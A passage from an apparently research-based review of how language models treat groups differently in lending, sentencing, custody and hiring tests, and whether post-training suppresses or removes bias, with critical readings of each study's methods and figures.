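Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood halved its gap, but the same instruction slightly increased Qwen's. The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusal. Without any instruction, the models chose "Other" significantly more often for minority areas in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. That count rose to 35 with the instruction to comply with the law and 29 with the instruction to act as an examiner, but fell to 15 with the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood. The paper's conclusion that anti-bias prompting makes this problem worse therefore holds for only two of the three instructions.

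The two studies' results are compatible because their methods differ in almost every way that might matter. Bowen and colleagues used a large commercial model, stated the applicant's race and repeated the instruction before each question. Agarwal and colleagues used small models, described a neighbourhood and put the instruction in the system message, which gives the model general directions before it sees the application. They warn that their chat format may have weakened the system message's effect. Nobody has yet tested the same instructions on both kinds of model, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

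A lender also can't assume that the more encouraging result applies to its own system. Bowen and colleagues tested their instruction only on applications that stated the applicant's race. An instruction might stop a model from responding to the word "Black" but have less effect on its response to a name, and a lender is more likely to see an applicant's name than a statement of their race.

Cook and Kazinnik make the related objection that prompting may hide a bias without removing it. They compared a model's internal activity on pairs of sentences that differed only in race, and found that a university's name produced some of the same activity as a direct mention of race. This makes the objection plausible, but they did not test anti-bias instructions. Instead, they used the difference in activity to adjust the model while it was running, which reduced the rate gaps by about a third on average.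 They seem to have tuned the adjustment on the same 197 applications they used to evaluate it, so it may work less well on new ones.

For now, an anti-bias instruction is worth trying because it takes almost no effort to add, but a lender would have to test it on its own model and prompt. The test should cover names and addresses, and check the reasons for refusal and the rates for every group as well as the gap in approvals.

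### Are language models worse than human lenders?

In 2023, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for conventional home-purchase loans, according to figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Differences in risk explain most of that gap, and *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* puts the remainder for minority applicants at one or two percentage points. This is the best benchmark for human decisions, and GPT-4 Turbo's results look quite different beside it depending on how the application signalled race:

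| | Gap in approvals | Gap in interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Human lenders, after accounting for risk | 1 to 2 points | 3 basis points (not significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race stated | 8.5 points | 35 basis points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Black or white names | 1.3 points | 10 basis points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, cities | 0.3 points (not significant) | 6 basis points |

When the application stated the applicant's race, GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in approvals was several times that of human lenders. When only a name suggested race, the model's gap was about the same as theirs. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different applicants with similar files, while the model's come from otherwise identical files. The human gap also covers minority applicants in general, not only Black applicants.

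The human rate gap in the table comes from Bowen and colleagues. They matched 1,000 approved mortgages to records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from lenders, which gave them the borrowers' real credit scores and payment histories. Other estimates of the human rate gap are also small. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Hurtado and Sakong, 2024) found almost no difference in borrowing costs between minority and otherwise identical white borrowers, but it did find a difference in access to loans, even among applicants to the same loan officer.

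Some lenders can discriminate even when average gaps are low. *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026) studied US legal actions over lending discrimination from 1991 to 2023. After settling claims of discrimination against Black borrowers, lenders refused significantly fewer Black applicants, which offset their earlier gap with competitors. This suggests that at least some of these lenders had been refusing people they could have approved, though a lender might also have relaxed its standards to avoid another lawsuit.

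Using the matched loans, Bowen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo's suggestions made a fair amount of financial sense when the prompt didn't mention race. Its suggested rates were better than real lenders' rates at predicting which borrowers would fall at least 30 days behind on payments, though this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for credit scores. After they adjusted for credit score and debts, its rates for Black and white borrowers didn't differ significantly. When the prompt disclosed the borrowers' real race, it suggested rates 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar finances.

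Bowen and colleagues argue that this extra charge is unlikely to maximise profit, because Black and white borrowers fell behind on their payments about equally often. The evidence for similar rates is weak. The estimated difference was 1.1 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from about 7 points lower for Black borrowers to 9 points higher, and only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind. The sample also includes only approved loans. Whether or not the argument about profit is right, the paired tests show that the race label itself changed the recommendation.

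### Has anyone been harmed?

None of these studies documents a real applicant who lost a loan or paid more because of a generative model. Bowen and colleagues sent invented versions of old applications to a model and did not observe a lender using its answers. Cook and Kazinnik describe their set-up as a worst case and acknowledge that using language models to make lending decisions is not standard practice. Agarwal and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of US mortgage lenders used some form of AI in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many used generative models or how the models affected applicants.

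The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no harm has occurred. Applicants see only their own decision, not the one an otherwise identical applicant of another race would have received. They also may not know that a language model summarised their file or drafted their refusal letter. Regulators could find such cases by examining lenders' records, but *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that the US federal government has largely stepped back from enforcing anti-discrimination law in lending and housing. California's legislature has passed a bill that would let the state do more of this enforcement.

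## Do language models treat parties to legal cases differently?

Language models treat parties differently in tests, but the size and direction of the difference vary between models. Models have changed the sentence for the same crime when researchers altered the defendant's sex or savings, or the judge's savings. In mock trials, older models convicted defendants more often when the defendants' words were in African American English. In a custody test, three of four models favoured a mother over a father more than the facts of the case explained. None of these tests affected a real party.

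### One judgment in 161 versions

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the largest test, had 16 language models act as judges under Chinese criminal law. The researchers started with 1,100 real judgments and chose 65 facts ("labels") that should not affect a sentence. Twenty-five concern the defendant, the victim or the circumstances of the crime, such as the defendant's ethnicity or savings. The other 40 concern the proceedings, such as the judge's age, the level of the court, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The labels have 161 possible values in total, and combining each value with each judgment gives the 177,100 versions in the researchers' dataset, JudiFair.

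The versions of a judgment differ only in a short statement such as "Defendant is female". Hu and colleagues prompted the model to apply Chinese law and to give the crime, the verdict, the type of sentence and its length in months. They left out cases in which the law makes a label relevant. For example, a defendant's occupation can matter when the crime is bribe-taking by an official.

### Inconsistency, bias and unequal error

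JudiFair measures unfairness in three ways. Suppose a model sentences male defendants in ten burglary cases to 24 months each, and two of the ten sentences change when the researchers change every defendant to a woman.

Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the output changes, whether the sentence gets longer or shorter, so here it is 20%. If one sentence rises to 30 months and the other falls to 18, inconsistency is still 20%, although women do no worse on average.

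Bias means that the sentences move systematically in one direction. If both sentences rise to 30 months, women get 1.2 months more on average, and the same pattern across hundreds of cases would be hard to put down to chance. Hu and colleagues test for this with a regression:

ln(*S* + 1) = *a* + *bV* + *c* + *e*

*S* is the sentence in months, *V* is 1 for the changed value (female) and 0 for the reference value (male), *a* is a constant, *c* is specific to the judgment and *e* is random error. Because of *c*, the regression compares versions of the same case. A *b* of 0.05 means the sentence is about 5% longer.

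Unequal error compares the model's sentences with the real judge's. If the judge gave 27 months in all ten cases, the model is off by three months whether it gives 24 or 30, so its errors are equal for men and women even though it is biased against women. If the judge gave 12 months, the average error is 12 months for men and 13.2 for women.

This third measure adds less than it seems to. In the dispute over COMPAS, each defendant had their own outcome, but JudiFair compares the model's sentences for both versions of a case with the same real sentence. If a model's sentences are too long for everyone, the group it sentences more harshly will automatically have the larger errors.

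### What the models did

Hu and colleagues ran 15 of the models at a temperature of zero. These are some of the results:

| Model | Outputs that changed | Significant biases | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 17% | 39 | 48 months |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | 10% | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14% | 30 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 26 | 61 |
| GLM 4 Flash | 8% | 26 | 73 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 55% | 22 | 46 |
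| Mistral Small 3 | 19% | 19 | 70 |
| LFM 40B | 59% | 12 | 111 |

The paper gives the average inconsistency as "over 15%" in one sentence and around 18% in the next, but its results for the 15 models average 21%. Two highly inconsistent models raise that average, and the median is 17%. Some of the inconsistency may be unrelated to the labels, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt even at a temperature of zero, and the measure doesn't subtract this variation.

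The evidence of bias is stronger because the regression tests for a consistent direction. It made 96 comparisons for each model (161 values minus one reference value for each of the 65 labels). At the significance threshold of 0.1, chance would produce about ten significant results. Fourteen of the 15 models had far more. The exception, LFM 40B, had 12, which could easily be chance. This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is doubtful because they all reuse the same judgments, but dependence is unlikely to explain counts of 25 or 39.

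Unequal error was also common. It was significant on both of the paper's tests for thirteen models and on one test for LFM 40B. The detailed results for this measure contain at least one mistake, since the list for Mistral Small 3 repeats the model's bias results line by line.

Most of the listed biases change a sentence by between 1% and 10%. On a five-year sentence, 3% is just under two months. The models' ordinary errors were much larger, averaging 65 months, or 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so the models must often have been far too harsh. Errors this large would be a serious problem for a court that used one of these models to set sentences, even if the model were unbiased.

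### Did the models learn this from real courts?

Hu and colleagues argue that the models' biases tend to mirror those of human judges. As examples, they say that models generally treat women more leniently and that they punish people with rural household registration more harshly, as research on Chinese courts has found. The paper's list of significant effects doesn't support either example.

Nine models in the list show a significant difference between male and female defendants. Three gave women shorter sentences, by 3% to 4%, but six gave them longer ones, by 4% to 11%. The same six gave ethnic-minority defendants shorter sentences than Han Chinese defendants. As published, the list contradicts the text. A mix-up over the reference group in some of the regressions could produce these results, in which case the text might be right and the list wrong.

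The label in the rural registration example compares defendants registered locally with those registered in another province, not rural people with urban people. The listed effects are also tiny and mixed, with sentences for defendants from another province about 1% longer in two models and about 2% shorter in two others.

The level of the court is a better example. Eleven models gave significantly longer sentences when the prompt placed the same case in a higher court, and no model is listed as giving shorter ones. In China, higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model trained on judgments could learn to associate those courts with long sentences. Most of the listed effects of pretrial restrictions, such as detention, are also longer sentences, perhaps for a similar reason. However, a model might have learned either link from textbooks or news reports, and Hu and colleagues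 did not examine any training data.

They also argue that some of the bias must come from outside court records, because Chinese judgments rarely mention sexual orientation. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 gave gay and bisexual defendants sentences 4% to 5% longer than heterosexual ones. Two other models showed smaller effects in the same direction, and DeepSeek R1 32B gave gay defendants slightly shorter sentences. The argument is reasonable but limited, and general prejudice in web text is a plausible source of the bias.

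But a model may also react to a statement because it is strange. Ordinary judgments do not say that the judge has no savings, yet this statement significantly changed the sentences given by at least eight models. At least five of them gave longer sentences when the judge had no savings, and three gave shorter ones, including a reduction of 40% in LFM 7B. It is hard to think of a prejudice in either court records or web text that would explain this. Some of the other differences could be equally arbitrary. They would still be unfair to the defendant, but better data could not easily fix them.

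### Are more accurate models more biased?

Hu and colleagues report that models with smaller errors tended to have more significant biases, and suggest that learning the patterns in real judgments makes a model both more accurate and more biased. If so, fine-tuning a model on more judgments would improve its predictions but make it less fair, which would be worrying for courts.

The evidence that more accurate models have more biases is weak. The correlation between average error and the number of biases is −0.70 across the 15 models, but much of it comes from LFM 40B, which had by far the largest errors and the fewest biases. Without that model, the correlation weakens to −0.42, and a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in seven. The most accurate model, DeepSeek R1 32B, had fewer biases than average.

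The number of biases found also depends on how easy they are to detect. If the prison sentences a model gives vary randomly, a small consistent difference is hard to distinguish from the noise. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1, Phi 4's count fell from 39 to 12, while the share of its outputs that changed rose from 17% to 77%. A lower count of this kind would help defendants little, because the model's decisions also became less consistent.

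Hu and colleagues found no significant link between a model's bias and its size, country of origin or release date. Developers released all 16 models between January 2024 and January 2025, so the study is little evidence of whether newer models are less biased. Most were small or medium-sized models that don't reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

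### Mock trials in two dialects

JudiFair states each fact about the parties openly. A court file can also reveal a person's background through their own words, such as a witness statement or a letter to the judge. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) studied this in 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation changes "I be" to "I am". They also used 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not translations of each other. The prompts never mentioned race.

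In one experiment, the model had to convict or acquit a speaker on trial for an unspecified crime, with the speaker's tweet as the only evidence. In another, it had to choose between life imprisonment and death for a speaker described as having committed first-degree murder.

| | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentences | 27.7% | 22.8% |

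These figures combine the translated pairs with the unrelated tweets, so some of the gap may come from what people said as well as how they said it. Hofmann and colleagues report that the results were broadly consistent in the two settings. The conviction gap appeared in all four models that could do the task, and the gap in death sentences appeared in every model except T5, where one of the smaller versions went against the pattern.

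The researchers also tested texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors. They concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the stereotypes they found.

The experiment is a very crude simulation of a trial. A tweet about a bad dream isn't evidence of guilt or innocence, so the model has only irrelevant cues on which to base a verdict. Real case files contain evidence that could outweigh the effect of dialect, just as strong finances reduced the effect of race in the mortgage tests. Hofmann and colleagues also counted which verdict the model preferred, so a slight difference in probability could change the verdict. The experiment is good evidence that these models responded to dialect, but the 6.6-percentage-point gap doesn't predict how many more people a court using such a model would convict.

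Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the prejudice comes from pre-training text, including posts that parody African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to filters that remove the dialect from corpora. A shortage of text in the dialect could explain why a model misinterprets it, but the prejudice against its speakers more likely comes from the text that remains. Neither paper tested these explanations by training a model on different data.

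### Does dialect still matter in newer models?

Two studies from 2026 found that it does, although they measured impressions of people and not verdicts. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models between January and March, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 35 short texts in both dialects with the same content and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them:

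| Judgment | Change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 percentage points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −15 | not stated |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The first two gaps are the largest but the hardest to interpret, since a model might call a text unprofessional only because it is informal. Törnberg rejects this defence, arguing that African American English has consistent rules of its own. The result for anger was statistically significant in nine of the 19 models. It matters more in court because a judge who reads that a defendant's letter sounds angry may doubt the defendant's remorse. The study used few texts, and they are somewhat artificial because Törnberg inserted features of the dialect from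 a list instead of collecting real speech.

Names had much less effect than dialect. In a separate experiment with biographical texts, the models called people with Black names aggressive only 1.2 percentage points more often than people with white names, and the difference was significant in just one model. A court that tested its system only by swapping names could therefore miss the much larger effect of dialect.

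Many legal disputes also require a judge to compare two people's accounts. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate each tweet from 1 to 5 for traits such as intelligence, rudeness and incoherence. The models rated the African American English versions more negatively, and the gap grew when the prompt showed both versions side by side. It grew again when the prompt named the dialects. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

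This suggests that a model could be more biased when asked which of two witnesses is more credible than when assessing each statement separately. But Kondapally and colleagues did not test witness statements, and neither they nor Törnberg repeated the mock trials. Their results show that the underlying associations have survived in newer models, but not whether those models would still convict speakers of African American English more often.

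### A mother and a father with the same problem

People also use language models to assess their legal position before they go to court. For *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) wrote a realistic Czech divorce case and asked four models how the parents should divide their time with the children. In each version, one parent had one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent.

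The researchers called the parents Adam and Eve in half the versions and Parent 1 and Parent 2 in the rest. They needed the neutral versions because Eve took parental leave and earns less than Adam, so a model could give her more time for reasons other than her sex. The table shows the average share of the children's time that each parent received when that parent was the one with the problem. The last column is the gap between Eve and Adam minus the gap between Parent 2 and Parent 1, in percentage points.

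| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Extra gap with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 35% | 33% | 32% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 49% | 32% | 35% | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 33% | 27% | 30% | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 41% | 39% | 42% | 0 |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam, but in Llama 3.3 the circumstances of the case account for the whole gap. Harašta and colleagues write that every model gave Eve more time than the neutral baseline, but Llama 3.3 did not. Some bias may also go undetected in the neutral versions, because a model could treat the parent who took parental leave as the mother.

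Claude Haiku 4.5's largest gaps look suspicious. When Eve was violent towards Adam, the model gave her 68% of the children's time, while Parent 2 got 30% for the same behaviour. When the problem was controlling the children's social contacts, the figures were 60% and 38%. In both cases, Eve's share is close to the other parent's share in the neutral version. The model, or the script that processed its answers, may sometimes have swapped the two parents' shares. This is hard to check because the researchers generally didn't keep the full answers. If it happened, it accounts for much of the 15-point gap.

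The study has 2,494 usable answers, all about one family. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, which shows how much a model's answers vary but not whether the result would hold for a different couple. They discarded the 13% of answers that contained no usable ratio. Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and did not test them for statistical significance.

They also did not trace the pattern to training data, but older Czech custody decisions are a possible source. Courts gave sole custody to the mother in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024, while custody for both parents rose from 5.2% to 27.4%. A model trained mostly on older cases would predict more time for mothers than they now get. A father who reads that prediction might decide that going to court is pointless, so it could do harm before any judge sees the case.

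### Some courts get worse answers than others

A model can also treat people unequally by being more accurate about some courts than others. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that models invented answers about case law more often for some courts and jurisdictions than for others. This harm is separate from prejudice, since the model may have no negative association with anyone involved.

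Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about a country's supreme court but only 50% of questions about its county courts. A company with an appeal before the supreme court would usually get accurate information, while a tenant facing eviction in a county court would get wrong answers half the time. The tenant is also less likely to have a lawyer who would notice an invented case. A paired test that changes only the tenant's race wouldn't detect this problem, because both versions would involve the same court and get equally bad answers.

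Gaps in legal corpora are a likely cause, and removing prejudiced text would not fill them. A model that looks up cases before answering might invent fewer, but it can only find published judgments. The models in the 2024 study are now old, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

### Has bias affected a real ruling?

The best-known AI failures in real courts are factual errors, such as those in an opinion by Judge Julien Neals, which he blamed on an intern's use of generative AI. Bias in a ruling is harder to spot, because a defendant's sentence can be two months too long without seeming unusual.

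To show that a model's bias affected a ruling, someone would need to know which model and prompt the court used, then run a paired test on the same case file. Even a clear difference in the results would not prove that the bias affected the ruling, because the judge might have reached the same decision without the model. Parties can rarely start this check where courts don't have to disclose their use of AI, as in Rio de Janeiro.

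## Does later training remove the bias that the data put in?

Post-training changes how models treat different groups, but there is little evidence that it removes the associations they learned from their training data. It may also help explain why Bowen et al. and Agarwal et al. found models that treated Black applicants or minority neighbourhoods worse, while other tests found no gap, or one that favoured minority applicants.

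Post-training might suppress a bias that remains in the model, or it might overcorrect and push decisions the other way. The tests also use different models, prompts and ways of signaling race, which could produce conflicting results even if post-training had no effect on bias. More than one of these explanations could be true.

### Tests that favour women and minorities

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for biases that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning. A language model reads 30 sample files and suggests details that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's gender or tone. The software writes two versions of each test file, one that emphasises the detail and one that plays it down or removes it. The researchers counted a detail as a bias if it significantly changed decisions and the tested model cited it in no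 more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

One study searched for biases in seven models when they chose job applicants to interview, approved loans and admitted students to university. In six of the models, it found 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minority groups. The three demographic biases it found in the seventh, Grok 4.1 Fast, also favoured women or minority groups.

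The loan task used 2,500 invented applications. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model approved the version with the given trait:

| Model | Woman | Ethnic minority | Fluent English | Formal tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1 | – | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | – | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 | – | 2.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.7 | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.1 | – | – | – |
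| QwQ-32B | 2.2 | 2.2 | – | – | 
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 6.0 | – | – |

A dash means that the search found no significant effect, did not test the trait, or excluded it because the model mentioned it too often. Where the search tested a trait in several ways, the table gives the largest effect.

One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the debts as too great a concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, and never gave religion as a reason.

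The totals of 22 and 21 overstate the independent evidence, because the search often tested the same trait several times in different wording. Counting each combination of model and task once leaves 12 that favour women and 10 that favour minorities, out of a possible 18. The totals also omit biases stated openly in the models' output, which might have run in either direction. Even so, none of the hidden biases ran the other way, which is striking.

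Both Gemma models did, however, favour fluent English and a formal tone. This could hurt immigrants and people who write in a dialect, much as African American English counted against defendants in Hofmann and colleagues' mock trials.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, including mortgages, small-business loans and parole. The model was more likely to favour women, non-binary people and non-white people than white men, but less likely to favour older people. Claude 2.0 is older than GPT-4 Turbo, which treated Black applicants worse, so bias against minorities has not simply given way to bias in their favour over time.

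### Equal approvals, different internals

In a draft paper, Tripathy and Buckmann looked inside models that showed no racial gap. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a Black-associated name and the other had a white-associated name.

Google's Gemma 3 12B approved 27.13% of the Black-name versions and 27.27% of the white-name versions. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 of which favoured the white name and 10 the Black name. The margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the test would probably have detected a gap as large as the 1.3-point one that names produced in GPT-4 Turbo. Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B showed no gap either.

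A language model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers called activations. Tripathy and Buckmann compared the activations for the two versions just before the model answered. In Gemma, the size of the average difference grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

Much of this growth may reflect a general increase in the size of the activations. The difference was about 1% of their overall size at both layer 24, where it began to grow, and layer 46, where it peaked. A model could also represent that a name is more common among Black Americans without treating a person with that name as a worse borrower, so the difference isn't necessarily a prejudice.

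To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers magnified it and added it to the activations for white-name applications that Gemma had approved. In some middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all of the 32 approvals into refusals. That is a very large change, but the refusals weren't simply a result of disrupting the model, because shifting the activations for approved Black-name applications in the opposite direction had little effect. Adding differences between names from the same racial group also had much less effect.

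This is good evidence that Gemma contains a racial signal that can affect lending decisions, but approvals were equal when the signal was left at its natural strength. The intervention also had different effects in other models. It mainly changed decisions on Black-name applications in Qwen2.5 and made Llama's output incoherent. The results therefore don't show that the models share a hidden prejudice against Black borrowers.

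The results also do not show that post-training made Gemma's decisions equal. The version without post-training approved every application, whatever the credit score, so it is not a useful comparison.

### Does post-training suppress bias or remove it?

Yahia and colleagues compared three small models before and after post-training. They scrambled a model's representation of a word such as "Italy", then restored its activations one place at a time to see which places brought back its preference for a stereotyped sentence. The same places mattered before and after post-training. Activations from the earlier version also brought back the preference in the later one, and vice versa, which suggests that post-training left the underlying patterns largely intact.

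The strength of the preferences changed modestly and inconsistently. Stereotyping by profession rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. Racial stereotyping fell slightly in all three. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and none was judging loan files.

Training aimed specifically at bias can change outputs more. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, gave three open models neutral openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and recorded whether the continuation described a man or a woman. They fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples intended to reduce gender bias. The continuations became less stereotyped, but the models' activations still linked jobs with gender. The improvement did not always carry over when the models wrote stories.

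Training a model against one bias can also improve its results for other traits. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), training three models against gender bias raised their accuracy on a bias benchmark for all nine traits tested, with question types pooled. The average improvement ranged from 3.69% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 14.52% for Mistral 7B. Higher benchmark accuracy doesn't show that the models had lost their internal associations.

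Suppression can also produce a new error. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), post-trained models that process images and text declined to state a person's gender in answer to an open question when the picture did not make it clear. When they had to choose, some labelled a florist or nurse male even though their activations linked the job with women. This pattern was present before post-training, which strengthened it.

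Together, these studies support the idea that later training suppresses bias better than the idea that it removes it, but an association inside a model doesn't always influence what the model writes. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026), a student thesis, found that switching off neurons linked to stereotypes barely changed how likely small models were to produce stereotyped text. Earlier studies also found only weak correlations between internal and expressed bias, though Bouchouchi and colleagues found a more consistent correlation when they used the same prompts to measure both.

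### Does post-training overcorrect?

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models they tested, but acknowledge they have no direct evidence. One test they propose is to compare models before and after post-training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) made this comparison with ten pairs of models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. Each model chose between two invented job applicants 70,800 times, across 177 occupations. The CVs stated each applicant's gender, race and disability status.

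The study's figures imply these effects on an applicant's odds of selection:

| Applicant | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | +2.6% | +13.5% |
| Black rather than white | +1.9% | +10.0% |
| Disabled rather than not disabled | −3.4% | −8.4% |

All three effects grew, but none changed direction. The models already slightly favoured women and Black applicants, so this was not overcorrection in the strict sense, which would require a bias against these groups to become a bias in their favour.

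Much of the growth in the effects of gender, race and disability may have happened because post-training made the models' choices less random. Before post-training, qualifications had almost no influence on those choices. Afterwards, qualifications had 3.4 to 4.5 times as much influence, while the effects of gender and race were about five times as large and the effect of disability was 2.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, gender and race therefore became only about 10 to 50% more important, and disability became less important. The full increase would still affect applicants, but it is weaker evidence that fairness training made the models more biased.

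After post-training, the models treated women, Black applicants and disabled applicants relatively worse when the CV showed no work experience. If the same happens in lending, a model that favours minority applicants with full credit files could treat those with sparse files less favourably.

Post-training data can also have gaps. Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety examples used to train Olmo 3 and found that examples advocating equality for disabled people were 40% less common than those advocating racial equality. This might help explain the disability penalty, but nobody has trained the model on a more balanced set to test this.

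### How much depends on the test?

The same model can give different results in different tests. Llama 3.1 8B showed no gap when Tripathy and Buckmann changed only a name, but it refused minority-area applications much more often when Agarwal and colleagues stated the neighbourhood's ethnic make-up. Tamkin and colleagues also found smaller racial effects when they used names instead of explicit labels, and the effect for Black people was no longer significant.

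The task matters too. In Tripathy and Buckmann's test, names did not significantly affect Gemma 3 12B's mortgage approvals. But in Arcuschin and colleagues' tests, the same model chose applicants with African American names for interview 3.3 percentage points more often, and admitted students with white-sounding names 5.8 points less often. The mortgage prompt also required a one-letter answer, while the other tests let the model reason first.

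Differences between tests therefore explain much of the disagreement. They don't easily explain why nearly all the hidden demographic biases in Arcuschin and colleagues' study point the same way across models from several companies. Something common to the models' pre-training or post-training is a more likely cause, but the study can't show which stage is responsible.

### Can a test of outputs show that data caused the bias?

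A paired test can show that a name changed a model's decision, but not why. In a closed model, the corpus, the post-training examples and hidden instructions that the company adds to each prompt could each produce the same gap.

A finding of no gap is just as ambiguous. Suppose pre-training lowers a group's approval rate by five percentage points and post-training raises it by five. An outsider would see the same result as if neither stage had any effect.

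In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky fine-tuned two open pre-trained models, each on both its own instruction data and the other's. They repeated the training with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases. One was the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate.

Models that shared their pre-training had more similar biases than models that shared their fine-tuning data. The groups still overlapped heavily. The separation score was 0.104 when models were grouped by pre-training and 0.028 when they were grouped by fine-tuning data, where 1 means complete separation. The original models differed in design as well as in their corpora, so the experiment shows that pre-training mattered more, but not how much of its effect came from the data.

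A stronger experiment would train copies of one model on two corpora that differed only in the suspect text, such as prejudiced passages about borrowers. Researchers would then post-train two versions of each copy in the same way, except that only one version would see examples about fairness. They would repeat this with several random seeds and test every finished model on the same paired loan files. If the gap within pairs depended on the corpus, the data would be a cause. If the gap shrank or reversed only in the models trained on fairness examples, those examples would be responsible.

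Pre-training models on different corpora is possible on a small scale, although Itzhak and colleagues consider it too expensive. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 data recipes using one-billion-parameter models that were otherwise trained identically. The models' size is a harder problem than the expense, because models this small may be too poor at assessing loans for the results to apply to the models that banks use.

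### Does hidden bias matter if the decision is fair?

If a model makes the same decision whatever name is on the application, its internal associations have not harmed the applicant. A human loan officer can also know a stereotype and still judge applications fairly. On this view, a lender should focus on testing the model's decisions thoroughly. It should also treat a gap that favours women or minorities as a fault, because someone else with the same finances is then more likely to be refused.

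The argument is strong as long as the model and the way the bank uses it stay the same. But hidden bias can resurface when someone alters a model's instructions or trains it further. A bank might also feed a language model's activations directly into a conventional credit model, bypassing the final layer, where Gemma's racial difference almost disappeared. Testing the language model's written answers would then be a poor guide to the credit decisions, and the bank would need to run its paired tests on the whole system.

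## Can better selection and documentation of training text reduce bias?

If later training mostly suppresses bias, developers could try to keep it out of the model by changing the pre-training text. In experiments on small models, deleting abusive sentences and balancing sentences about men and women both lowered stereotype scores, but changing the sources or the quality filter had less predictable effects. These experiments measured stereotypes and abusive language, not decisions about borrowers or defendants.

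### Datasheets and data statements

A datasheet gives the makers' answers to standard questions about a dataset, such as why they built it, where the text came from, how they cleaned it and which uses they advise against. A data statement is similar but focuses more on people, recording which varieties of a language the text contains, who wrote it and who labelled it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists both among several documentation formats and notes that the field has no standard method.

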